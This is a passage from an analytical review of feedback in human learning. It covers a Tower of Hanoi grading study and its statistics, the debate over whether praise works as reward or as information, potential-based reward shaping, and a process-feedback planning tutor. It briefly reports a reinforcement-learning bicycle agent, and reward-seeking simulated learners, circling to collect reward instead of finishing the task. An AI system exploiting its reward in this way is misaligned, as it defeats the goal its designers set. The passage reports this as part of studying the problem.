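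The sub-goal group solved 5.5 percentage points fewer puzzles in training and 6 points fewer in transfer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in groups of 20, so the experiment does not show that sub-goals do harm. It also does not establish that sub-goals make grades more effective. The group with sub-goals and grades solved 13 percentage points more of the five-disk puzzles than the group with grades alone, but that difference is also uncertain once the analysis accounts for the small number of people.

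### Twenty people or a hundred puzzles?

For the five-disk puzzles, Gupta and colleagues report p = 0.039 for numeric feedback and p = 0.0007 for numeric feedback plus sub-goals, each compared with no feedback. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feedback had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

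The calculation depends on the number of independent observations. Each group attempted 100 transfer puzzles, but it had only 20 people, who attempted five each. Someone who understands the puzzle will probably solve most of their five, and someone who doesn't will probably fail most of them, so a person's fifth result adds less information than a result from someone new.

Treating repeated measurements as independent can make a nonsignificant result look significant. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example in which a researcher measures two rats ten times each. The p-value is 0.00000027 if the analysis treats the 20 measurements as independent, but 0.287 if it treats them as coming from two rats. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* reports that at least 53% of the papers in five leading neuroscience journals used designs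 with several observations per animal or cell, and that ordinary t-tests on such data produce too many false positives.

Gupta and colleagues used two-sample t-tests, and their training results suggest that they treated each puzzle, rather than each person, as a separate observation. They report p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ for sub-goals plus numeric feedback. With success rates of 94% and 58%, a test on 20 people per group would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, even if people in the same group differed only by luck. A test on 200 puzzles per group would give about 10⁻¹⁸, much closer to the published figure. The remaining difference may be because they tested percentage scores rather than success rates.

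A rough correction shows how much this could matter. For numeric feedback, the gain in transfer was 0.41 − 0.28 = 0.13. If all 100 puzzles in each group were independent, the standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary by chance, would be:

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.067

Dividing the gain by the standard error gives z ≈ 1.95, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for how much repeated or grouped measurements reduce the information in a sample, called the design effect:

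Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of results from each person and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With five puzzles per person and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 100 puzzles give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2 ≈ 1.48, and z falls to 1.3.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. It is an illustration, because the true correlation is unknown.

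| Assumed correlation within a person | Design effect | z for numeric feedback (+13 points) | z for sub-goal plus numeric feedback (+26 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.65 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Most of the within-group correlations in educational studies are between 0 and 0.2, but those are for different people, such as students in a seminar. One person's five attempts at nearly the same puzzle are probably more alike. With a correlation of 0.3, the 13-point gain is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 32. The 26-point gain is still statistically significant, with a range of about 6 to 46 points.

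The optional-feedback group's results are another reason for caution. Its members rarely saw a grade, yet their success rate on five-disk puzzles was 7 percentage points higher than the no-feedback group's and only 6 points lower than the numeric-feedback group's.

The evidence for grades is stronger if the comparison includes the sub-goal groups. Across the no-feedback, numeric, sub-goal and combined groups, the 40 people who saw a grade after every move solved 47.5% of the five-disk puzzles, compared with 25% for the 40 who saw none. With the same assumed correlation of 0.3, z for this 22.5-point difference is about 3.3. The comparison was unplanned, but it suggests that grades probably improved performance on the harder puzzles. How much they help without sub-goals is much less clear.

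The training gains remain statistically significant after the correction. With ten puzzles per person and a correlation of 0.3 between the same person's results, z is still above 4 for both groups that saw a grade after every move.

### What may have caused the gain

Even if the improvement on five-disk puzzles is real, it may come from finishing more training puzzles rather than from learning about individual moves. People who saw grades finished about nine training puzzles, while those without grades finished about six. The group with grades therefore saw more complete solutions and began the harder puzzles after a run of successes. A group that trained without grades but with a looser move limit would have helped separate these explanations, because its members would also have finished most of their puzzles.

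The changing score is another possible explanation. The points from the grades did not favour one solution over another, but a player who sees her score rise after a good move may try harder. Showing the grades without adding them to the score would have tested this.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Gupta and colleagues describe five separate experiments, each with participants recruited at random from the website. Nobody took a test before training. With only 20 people in a group, a few strong puzzle solvers could raise its success rate by several percentage points.

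### One session with one puzzle

Participants had 90 minutes for all fifteen puzzles, so they attempted the five-disk puzzles soon after the last grade. Gupta and colleagues did not test them again, so the results show immediate transfer but not how long it lasts.

In another experiment by Lowenscuss-Erlich and colleagues, 15 students practised the 15-move version of the puzzle 18 times in one session, without grades. When they came back a day or two later, their first attempt took more moves, and more time per move, than their last attempt had. They improved again with further practice. The gap between people who trained with grades and people who trained without them could therefore disappear overnight if the graded group forgets more, or grow if it forgets less. Callaway and colleagues tested their planning tutor after a delay and found that its benefits lasted at least 24 hours, but their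 feedback was about how people planned.

A computer can also calculate the puzzle's best move exactly, and that move is best for players of any level, whereas in chess the best move can depend on who is playing. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested this with 20 players and 600 games. Its program used records of human games to recommend moves that would work well given how people were likely to continue. The advice improved the results of weaker and intermediate players, and for strong players it worked about as well as advice from a top chess program. The experiment measured how well people played with help, not what they learned, but it suggests that grades based on perfect play could mislead a beginner in a task more complicated than the puzzle.

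There seems to be no direct replication of the Tower of Hanoi experiment. Researchers have tried other ways to help people make sequential decisions. For example, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that turns records of past decisions into short, readable tips, which give people a general rule instead of a grade for each move.

The closest recent study on games is *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). In it, 139 people played Connect Four and 111 played Othello with an AI assistant that had access to the best next move, then played similar positions alone. People did somewhat worse alone if the assistant had often told them the next move (a correlation of −0.24), and somewhat better if it had explained the current position (+0.23). People chose what to ask, so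 the type of help may not have caused the difference. Players who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for the answer.

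## Do people treat feedback as a reward or as information?

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, a player who made a good move saw the words "good move" and gained two points. The words gave information about the move, and the points were a reward. Most praise combines information and reward. A child who hears "well done" learns that she did the right thing and also enjoys hearing it.

On the reward account, people treat feedback like food or money and repeat whatever brought praise to get more of it. On the communication account, they treat feedback as a message about how good an action was and use it to get what they already wanted. This matters for training because someone who works for praise has less reason to continue when the praise stops.

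### After the praise stops

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue for the communication account with examples like this one. Allen doesn't care for short, clear sentences at first, but his mentor praises him for writing them. After Allen graduates, his mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing clearly.

If people treat praise only as a reward, a praised habit should fade once the praise stops. Suppose Allen values clear writing at 1 because each clear essay earned praise worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no more praise, the value falls to 0.5 after one essay, 0.25 after two and 0.03 after five. If Allen instead treats praise as information, he doesn't take its absence as a sign that the essay was bad, so his estimate stays at 1 until he has some other reason to change it.

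A learner who reads feedback as a message can also use it to judge actions that received no feedback. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach a shiny butcher's knife on the counter. If he takes the scolding as a comment on where his plan was heading, he can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are bad too.

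Allen's persistence in writing clearly does not show that he read the praise as information, because other things could keep him doing it. He may have come to enjoy clear sentences for their own sake, a separate process that Ho and colleagues call reward update. His new readers may reward him for them. He may also be repeating a habit, as in Collins's account, in which people strengthen whatever they do often. His persistence is evidence only against the idea that he cares about nothing but praise and has no habits.

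The Tower of Hanoi experiment cannot settle the question this way either, because players still earned points for solving the five-disk puzzles. Even someone who cared only about points had a reason to keep trying after the grades stopped.

### Going round in circles for points

The two accounts predict different behavior when a learner can earn the same praise repeatedly. Suppose a player moves from 0000 to 1000, one step closer to the target, and then moves back. If the moves are graded +2 and −2, she ends up where she started with no net gain in points.

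Now suppose the designer softens the penalty to −1 to avoid discouraging beginners. Each trip there and back earns +1. A player who cares only about getting as many points as possible, and has unlimited moves, should never finish the puzzle. A player who reads the grades as information doesn't have this problem, because the grades still mark one move as good and the other as bad.

The temptation depends on how much she cares about later points. One move from the target, she can finish and collect +2, or step back and forth forever. With a discount factor γ, the endless loop is worth:

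−1 + 2γ − γ² + 2γ³ − … = (2γ − 1) / (1 − γ²)

This comes to 4.2 at γ = 0.9, so she should keep looping, and to zero at γ = 0.5, so she should finish. The two options are equally good at a γ of about 0.82. A short-sighted reward collector would therefore behave sensibly even with badly designed grades.

Loops would have lost points overall in the actual experiment, even with a penalty of −1, because each one would have gained only one point and forfeited 20 in bonuses for unused moves.

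Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe. Their solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best, and that no other form guarantees this in every task. Potential works like height on a hill. A walker's climbs minus her descents add up to the same total by any route from the bottom to the top, and to zero if she returns to her starting point. The extra reward lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

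The puzzle's grades have this form if there is no discounting. Set Φ to −2 times the number of moves left. A move closer to the target then earns +2, a move away earns −2, and a sideways move earns 0. No choice of potential can produce +2 and −1, because a loop has to return to its starting height. (With discounting, fixed grades of +2 and −2 no longer match the formula exactly, but the direct route is still best because it collects the +2s soonest.)

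Machine learning researchers have run into the problem too. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### How people train a dog

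If teachers think of praise as a reward, they should avoid creating such loops. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by asking people to train a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path up one side of a garden and along the top to a house, without stepping on the flowerbeds. After each step, the trainer chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

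In the first experiment, 39 people responded to every possible step, each made by a different dog. For 36 of them, their feedback created at least one loop that they themselves indicated a dog would find rewarding. For example, a dog could walk most of the way to the house, turn back through the flowerbeds, get scolded and start again.

In two further experiments, each person trained one dog whose steps the researchers had scripted. The dog appeared to improve over several days, and near the end it walked the six-step loop through the garden. The table shows the average total of people's responses to that loop.

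| What people saw | People | Total for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps by different dogs | 39 | +1.20 |
| One dog, after two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The decline in the totals is hard to interpret because either view of praise could explain it. A trainer who sees praise as a reward might give less of it so that the dog can't collect more by repeating the loop, while a trainer who sees it as a message has little reason to keep repeating it once the dog has understood. People still gave some praise for correct steps, even after a week of perfect behaviour.

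In the final experiment, people trained simulated dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Some dogs tried to collect as much reward as possible, and others treated each response as information about whether the step was correct. The experiment had three versions, and in each one 180 people trained one learner each. In one version, the learner was a boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the white carpet. Trainers taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They were much better at teaching the whole task to learners that treated responses as information, because those that sought reward tended to walk back and forth for praise instead of entering the house.

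In simulations, a trainer could teach all the reward collectors by giving a large reward only for reaching the house and punishing wrong turns. People didn't switch to that approach when they saw their dog going in circles. If anything, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that best exploited it.

These results are strong evidence that people don't plan their praise to suit a learner that maximizes long-term reward. They are weaker evidence for Ho and colleagues' proposal that trainers reward correct steps and punish incorrect ones. Only 15 of the first 39 people fell into a group that matched this rule. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, which neither account predicted.

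The trainers might also have thought of praise as a reward but assumed that dogs care only about immediate rewards. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train dogs with different discount factors (γ) and learning rates. People did best with dogs that learned quickly and gave little weight to later rewards. The paper also shows that a learner that averages the feedback for each action, treating it as a sign of correctness, is mathematically equivalent to a reward-seeking learner with γ = 0. Teaching experiments can therefore distinguish feedback used as a reward from feedback used as information only if the learner takes later rewards into account.

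The first dog experiment provides some evidence against the idea that trainers assumed dogs were short-sighted. When the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, 35 of the 39 people said it would. They apparently believed dogs would put up with a scolding now for praise later. But the question spelled out the whole sequence, and people may not have thought that far ahead while training.

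### What do learners make of it?

Ho and colleagues studied teachers and say that researchers still need to test how learners interpret feedback. A learner may treat feedback as a reward even when the teacher meant it as information.

*Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the learner's perspective. In four experiments, people expected a punishment that sends a clear message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that does harm them. People looked for the message in a punishment and expected learning to depend on how easy that message was to work out. These results fit the communication account, but the experiments measured people's expectations about punishment rather than learning itself.

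Ho and colleagues review older research that provides more direct evidence. In experiments by Meyer and others, learners took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher did not know their ability. The pattern reversed when they thought the teacher did know it. If a teacher who knows a student well praises her for solving an easy problem, the student may conclude that the teacher expected very little. If praise were purely a reward, whether it was pleasant would not depend on what the teacher knew. Similarly, research on motivation finds that rewards that seem intended to control people tend to reduce their interest in a task, while rewards that inform people about their competence tend to increase it.

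All these studies involve feedback from another person. Ho and colleagues argue that learners first have to recognise that someone is trying to tell them something. They might not see a score on a screen that way, though the words "good move" make the intention fairly obvious.

In the puzzle experiment, grades did not add to the optional-feedback group's scores, so they were useful only as information. These players were reluctant to pay for grades, which does not fit well with the idea that people are keen to learn from them, though the players may have had other reasons not to ask.

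### Working backwards from moves to rewards

Gupta and colleagues tried to infer from players' moves how they used the grades. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the choices people made and looks for rewards that would make those choices sensible, whereas standard reinforcement learning starts with rewards and works out what to do.

People make mistakes, so Gupta and colleagues used a version called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which better moves are more likely but never certain. It uses three equations:

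- Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′)
- V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), adding over all moves a from state s
- P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here r(s) is the hidden reward for being in state s, s′ is the state that move a leads to, and P(a | s) is the probability of choosing move a in state s. If a player has three moves with action values of 2, 1 and 1, the equations give probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%. The program adjusts the hidden rewards to make the moves people made as likely as possible, with a penalty that keeps most rewards close to zero.

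Gupta and colleagues first mapped these rewards onto the puzzle's graph, using the second half of the training puzzles. For players without feedback, the rewards were spread over both the large triangle containing the target and the other large triangle that the largest disk could have moved to. For players who saw grades, and especially those who also had sub-goals, the rewards were more concentrated in the target's triangle and at the bottleneck leading to it. The researchers conclude that feedback makes learning more structured.

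Most of the difference between the groups' maps seems to reflect how often each group failed, which the success rates already measure. If a player goes to the wrong triangle and runs out of moves, the method explains her choice by assigning a reward to that triangle, though she may have been lost. When the researchers left out unsolved puzzles, the differences between the groups became less pronounced.

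### Four ways to use a grade

Gupta and colleagues then compared four models of how a player might use the grades. In the table, H is the grade for a move and k is a weight that the program fits to the data.

| Model | How the player values a move | What the grade is to her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Q | Nothing she uses directly |
| Action value | Q + kH | Evidence about how the move will turn out in the long run |
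| Reward | Q, recalculated after adding kH to r | An extra payoff for making the move |
| Grades only | kH | The only thing that matters |

For example, when the right step is to move one of the larger disks, one of the three legal moves is good and the other two are bad. With k = 0.5, the grades-only model gives the good move a probability of about 79%.

The researchers fitted these models to the 200 training attempts in the numeric-feedback group. They divided the attempts into six sets according to where the target was, with 27 to 41 attempts in each. They also fitted every model twice, once allowing a hidden reward in all 81 states and once in only eight important states. (The grades-only model has no hidden rewards, so this choice makes little difference to it.)

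A model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, even if the extra numbers mean nothing. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) correct for this by adding a penalty for each one:

- AIC = 2p − 2 log L
- BIC = p log(o) − 2 log L

Here p is the number of adjustable parameters, o is the number of observations and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed moves. Lower scores are better. These are the scores per attempt for one of the six sets, which had 34 attempts:

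| Model | 81 rewards: AIC | 81 rewards: BIC | 8 rewards: AIC | 8 rewards: BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 27.76 | 31.40 | 41.72 | 42.08 |
| Action value | 22.70 | 26.38 | 24.03 | 24.43 |
| Reward | 27.82 | 31.50 | 41.77 | 42.18 |
| Grades only | 24.66 | 24.70 | 24.76 | 24.80 |

With 81 rewards, AIC and BIC rank the two models differently. Before any penalty, the action-value model scores about 17.9 and the grades-only model about 24.6, where lower is better. AIC adds 4.8 to the action-value model's score for its 82 parameters, which leaves that model ahead, but BIC adds 8.5, which puts it behind. The grades-only model has one parameter, so its score barely changes.

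The other sets are similar. With 81 rewards, the action-value model has the best AIC in five of the six sets and the grades-only model in the other, but the grades-only model has the best BIC in all six. With eight rewards, the action-value model has the best AIC in all six sets and the best BIC in five. The grades-only model has a slightly better BIC in the remaining set.

Gupta and colleagues consider eight rewards more realistic and conclude that people treat feedback as a sign of how well a move will work in the long run. They also see some support for the grades-only model, so they think some players may have been trying only to get good grades.

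The way Gupta and colleagues counted observations also favours the action-value model. They counted each attempt as one observation, although an attempt contains many moves and the models predict each move separately. Counting moves instead would increase the BIC penalty for each extra parameter. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the grades-only model would then win on BIC in all six sets, even with eight rewards.

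### Why the winning model does not settle the question

The reward model's poor result in this comparison does not rule out that players treated grades as rewards. The theorem of Ng and colleagues predicts this result either way, because grades of +2 and −2 are close to the safe form, and adding them to the rewards of someone who plans ahead should hardly change her choices. As predicted, in 11 of the 12 comparisons the reward model's AIC is worse than the ignore model's by almost exactly the penalty for one extra parameter, so adding the grades as rewards did not improve the fit.

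Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a related result about learning. Suppose one learner receives extra rewards of the safe form, and another receives none but starts with higher estimates for states with more potential. Given the same experiences, they will choose each action with the same probability, so their choices can't show which one is collecting extra rewards and which one began with better information.

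The reward model also assumes that the player plans ahead. If she cares only about her next move, γ is zero and she values a move at r(s) + kH. Since r(s) is the same for every move available from that state, only kH affects her choice, as in the grades-only model. A player who wants only the next +2 therefore makes the same choices as one who trusts the grade completely as a measure of long-term value.

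The action-value model has a similar ambiguity, as Gupta and colleagues themselves point out. The fitting method uses action values only to calculate the probability of each move. Adding kH to a player's estimate of a move's value gives the same probabilities as leaving the estimate unchanged and biasing her choice towards moves with good grades. The fit therefore can't show whether she has learned that a move leads to the target or has merely acquired a leaning towards it.

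A more basic problem is that the models treat players as if they knew the grade of every possible move before choosing, but the message appeared only after the move. A player reaching a state for the first time could not have used the grades for its moves. She might remember a grade if she came back, or apply a pattern she had noticed in earlier puzzles, but the models don't include memory or learning.

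The term kH may therefore not reflect any use of feedback. H is the program's rating of each move, so anyone who plays well will tend to choose moves with a high H, even if they have never seen a grade. Restricting the hidden rewards to eight states adds to this concern because it leaves the ignore model with few ways to describe good play. In the set shown above, the restriction raises the ignore model's AIC from 27.76 to 41.72, but the action-value model's only from 22.70 to 24.03. The grades can make up for most of the lost rewards because they already contain the solution to the puzzle.

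Gupta and colleagues could check this by fitting the same models to the players who received no feedback, using the grades they would have seen. They collected these players' moves but fitted the four models only to the numeric-feedback group. If kH improves the fit about as much for people who never saw a grade, it is measuring skill. They could also run the check on the five-disk puzzles, where nobody saw grades.

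A larger k in the graded group would not by itself show that players used the grades, because that group also played better. The model would need a version of H that starts at zero and changes only when the player sees a grade. If that version predicted her later moves better than her general skill did, that would show the grades had influenced her.

Even that fit could not separate information from reward, because grades of +2 and −2 lead players towards the target whether they treat the grades as information or as reward. An experiment could separate the two by changing the penalty to −1, removing the move limit and the bonus for unused moves, and telling players that points don't affect their pay. People who treat the grades as information should still finish the puzzle, while far-sighted players who enjoy collecting points should move in circles to collect more.

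## Is it better to judge the decision or the thinking behind it?

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, two players who made the same move got the same grade, even if one had worked it out and the other had guessed. Process feedback, which evaluates how a person reached a decision, could distinguish between them. Software can't observe thinking directly, so Callaway and colleagues graded people's clicks in their planning game. People who trained with this feedback did much better on later tests that gave no feedback. Those who got feedback on their moves did no better than people who got none, which seems to contradict the Tower of Hanoi results.

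### A game that shows people planning

The player guides a spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners in three moves. She can set off in three directions, and each leads through a second location to a fork, so there are six routes, each to a different corner. Every location holds a reward, which may be negative, and she collects the rewards along her route. The rewards are hidden at first, but before moving she can click on a location to reveal its reward for $1 in game money.

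For each trial, the program draws new rewards of ±2 or ±4 at the first step, ±4 or ±8 at the second, and ±24 or ±48 at the corners. Someone who clicks on the nearest locations first is planning one step at a time, while someone who starts with the corners is choosing a goal first and the route later. Clicks are an imperfect record of thought, since people may also plan without clicking.

To find the best way to plan, Callaway and colleagues treated planning itself as a sequential decision task. The state is what the player knows, called her belief state, and the actions are the available clicks plus the decision to stop and move. The best strategy is to click on corners until one shows +48, then go there without checking any locations on the way. If no corner shows +48, she should go to the best one and look at earlier locations only to break a tie.

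Ignoring the earlier locations is reasonable because the first two steps together can add or subtract at most 12 points. A route to a +48 corner is therefore worth at least 36 points, which is the most a route to a +24 corner can be worth.

### How to grade a click

The grade for a click depends on how much worse it is than the best one available:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Here b is the belief state, c is the click the player made, and c′ ranges over everything she could have done, including stopping. Q is the score she can expect, after paying for her clicks, if she plans perfectly from then on. The loss is the negative of the advantage under perfect play, so the best click has a loss of zero.

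The tutor imposed no delay after a best click and a delay of 2 + *a* × loss seconds after any other choice, with *a* set so that moving without any planning led to a 42-second delay. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (Skirzynski et al., 2021) used the same game and put the best strategy's average score at about 40 points. Someone who moves without clicking can expect to score 0, a loss of about 40 points, so *a* is roughly one second per point.

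A wrong click could never lose a player more than its $1 fee, because players could ignore what they found. The tutor therefore made them wait between two and three seconds after every wrong click. The waits punished players heavily for not planning and only lightly for planning in the wrong order. To show them the right order, the tutor also highlighted the locations they should have clicked on.

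After the first move of each trial, the program showed a second group whether they had set off in the best direction and, if not, which direction was best. Each mistake brought a delay based on the points it had lost them. A third group practised without feedback.

### Better scores, even a day later

In each experiment, people trained for ten trials and then took a test without feedback. The scores below run from 0 (choosing routes at random) to 100 (the best strategy or a close approximation to it). Each row is a different group of people.

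| Test | No feedback | Feedback on moves | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, immediately | 77.0 | 73.5 | 94.4 |
| Harder game, immediately | 57.5 | 57.0 | 74.6 |
| Harder game, 24 hours later | 57.6 | 49.0 | 81.2 |
| Game with no obvious structure, immediately | 59.0 | 63.0 | 77.2 |
| Planning a road trip, immediately | 43.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |

The first experiment had 151 participants. Those who received process feedback scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than those who received no feedback and 0.68 higher than those who received feedback on their moves, which are moderate differences relative to the variation between individuals. Callaway and colleagues ran their statistical tests on one average score per person, which avoids the error of treating repeated attempts as separate people.

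In the harder game, people routed an aeroplane through five steps instead of three, and each click cost $3. Rewards still varied most at the final step, so it still made sense to click there first. Process feedback raised scores by about 17 points compared with no feedback.

The 24-hour test used this harder game, so it measured transfer after a delay rather than retention of the trained task. Of the 297 people who trained, 248 came back, and similar proportions dropped out of each group. The process group now scored about 24 points higher than the group without feedback. Different people took the immediate and delayed tests, so this doesn't show that the skill grew overnight. The group with feedback on moves scored 8.6 points lower than the group without feedback, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

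This is better evidence of learning than the puzzle experiment, because participants did a new task after a delay and without feedback. But the delay was only one day, and they began the second session with a reminder of how the game worked.

### Starting at the end

Nearly all the benefit of process feedback seems to have come from the habit of clicking on a corner first. On the first experiment's test, people who had received process feedback did this in 97.7% of trials, compared with 66.1% for people without feedback and 64.5% for those with feedback on their moves.

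Callaway and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. Starting with a corner was associated with a gain of 67 points. Process feedback made this about 32 percentage points more common, so the habit should have added roughly 0.32 × 67 ≈ 21 points. In the full analysis, this path accounted for 21.9 points and everything else for −4.2, a value indistinguishable from zero.

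The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to start with a corner. Attentive people may have been more likely both to start there and to score well for other reasons. Clicking a corner is also the first step of the best strategy, so people who did it were bound to do better. Still, the result suggests that the tutor taught a simple rule about where to look, and that people didn't improve just by trying harder.

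A fourth experiment tested whether process feedback works without such a convenient rule. Rewards at every step were ±5 or ±10, so no step mattered more than the others. The best strategy involved complicated decisions about when to stop. Process feedback still raised scores by about 18 points over no feedback. The share of trials on which people used a sophisticated, near-optimal strategy rose from 0.6% to 16.8%. Most people therefore improved without learning anything close to the full strategy.

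### A road trip

In the fifth experiment, people trained on the spider game and then planned a cheap road trip. They looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a search engine, and each search took time they had to pay for. The trip had to end in a city with an airport. Hotels in those cities cost $100 to $380, while hotels elsewhere cost $130 to $145, so a good planner would check the airport cities first.

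Each group had between 233 and 253 people. Those with process feedback scored 8.3 points more than those who had practised without feedback, a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations. Their 3.4-point lead over those with feedback on moves was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). People with process feedback checked an airport city first on 46.3% of trials, compared with 39.4% in both of the other groups that had trained on the game.

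Before the road-trip task, participants answered questions about what the game had taught them and how they could use it to plan a road trip. Few workplaces would offer such a strong hint. Callaway and colleagues say the effect is probably an upper limit on what to expect in real life. The case for process feedback is therefore strong for tasks that closely resemble the trained one, but weak for tasks that share only its logic.

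### The wait or the explanation?

The tutor both made people wait and showed them what they should have done. In the sixth experiment, Callaway and colleagues separated the two by giving 417 people one, both or neither. These are the test scores:

| | No delay penalty | Delay penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Better click not shown | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Better click shown | 71.8 | 87.5 |

Only the combined feedback did significantly better than no feedback. Callaway and colleagues conclude that both parts, especially the penalty, are critical to the tutor's success.

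The evidence is stronger for the penalty than for the explanation. Averaged across the rows, the penalty added 8.8 points. That is about 2.2 standard errors, as estimated from the published confidence intervals, so it is unlikely to be chance. Averaged across the columns, showing the better click added 2.9 points, or 0.7 standard errors. Among people who had the penalty, it added 9.8 points, which falls just short of significance on the same rough calculation.

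A delay without an explanation is purely evaluative feedback. It raised scores by only 1.9 points, so this experiment gives little support for grading people's thinking without also telling them what to do. An explanation without a penalty did no better. People may have skipped over the highlighted clicks when mistakes carried no penalty, though the experiment did not measure attention.

### Why did grading moves help in the puzzle?

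In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, people who saw a grade after every move solved more puzzles and probably did better on harder ones afterwards. In the spider game, feedback on moves had no measurable effect, even though it also told people the right answer. This is most likely because a move meant something different in each task.

Callaway and colleagues judged moves using all the rewards, including those the player had not seen, so the grade on a move was a poor guide to whether she had planned well. Suppose she plans perfectly, finds a +48 corner and heads for it. If another direction also leads to a +48 corner, with slightly better rewards on the way, the program would mark her move as wrong, although she made the best choice with the information she had. A rough calculation from the reward probabilities suggests this would happen to a perfect planner on about one trial in five. Someone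 who never clicked would still choose the best direction about a third of the time.

The correction was also useless on the next trial, because "You should have moved left" applied only to the current set of rewards, which the program was about to replace. In the puzzle, by contrast, the player could see everything and could use a bad grade on her next move. The rules also stayed the same from trial to trial, so patterns she noticed in the grades could help her later.

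Callaway and colleagues could have judged moves using only the rewards players had uncovered. That would have been fairer, but it would have taught players little, because choosing the best route based on the rewards they can see is easy. Players go wrong in the spider game by looking in the wrong places, and only feedback on their clicks can show them that. The puzzle has nothing to uncover, so a mistake in planning usually shows up as a bad move.

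The amount of feedback may matter too. The group with feedback on moves got one grade per trial, or ten in total. Someone who plans perfectly clicks about three times per trial and then stops, so the process group got roughly four times as many grades. That group also got its grades during planning, when people could still change course. Callaway and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of what the feedback was about from the effects of its amount and timing. In the puzzle, someone who solved all ten training puzzles saw at least 80 grades.

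Limited room for improvement is a weaker explanation for why feedback on moves didn't help. People without feedback already scored 77 in the original game, so feedback on moves had limited scope to help. But they scored only about 57 in the harder game, where process feedback helped and feedback on moves still didn't.

The results of the two experiments also conflict less than they seem to. The puzzle's most impressive results come from training, when people could still see the grades, whereas Callaway and colleagues report tests without feedback. On the puzzle's test without grades, the gain from grades alone was uncertain. There is no good evidence that feedback on thinking is better in general. These results suggest that feedback should address the step where people make mistakes, which in some tasks is the move itself.

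### When the information is unreliable

A click in the spider game always shows the true reward. In *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024) made the task more realistic by having each click show only a noisy estimate of the reward. People planned flights across a network of 60 airports and could check the same airport more than once.

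The program combined the estimates for them. If the current estimate is μ with precision τ, and a new reading o has precision τₒ, the updated estimate is:

(τμ + τₒo) / (τ + τₒ)

Suppose a reading is twice as precise as what the player knew beforehand. A first reading of 30 moves her estimate from 0 to 20. If a second reading is 0, her estimate falls to 12. A second reading is worth the fee when two destinations are close enough for it to change her choice.

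The tutor started people on a map of 8 airports and built up to 60. At each size it demonstrated the strategy, then offered a choice of clicks that always included the best one. After a wrong choice, it imposed a delay and showed the right answer. A second group had a dummy tutor with the same format but random demonstrations and feedback, and a third practised without a tutor. Heindrich and colleagues recruited 330 people and excluded 37.

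On ten test trials without help, the median score was 22.7 for the tutored group, 14.1 for the dummy-tutor group and 11.5 for people who had practised alone. The strategy the tutor taught scored 22.4 on the maps the tutored group was tested on. As in the spider game, people mainly learned where to look first. The tutored group began by checking a final destination on 84% of trials, compared with 55% for the dummy-tutor group and 23% for those who had practised alone. They learned little about when to check an airport twice.

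The dummy tutor makes it unlikely that people improved just from seeing more of the task. But the real tutor combined feedback with demonstrations and a limited choice of clicks, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed. Nobody got feedback on their moves, and the test came straight after training.

### Feedback on asking for help

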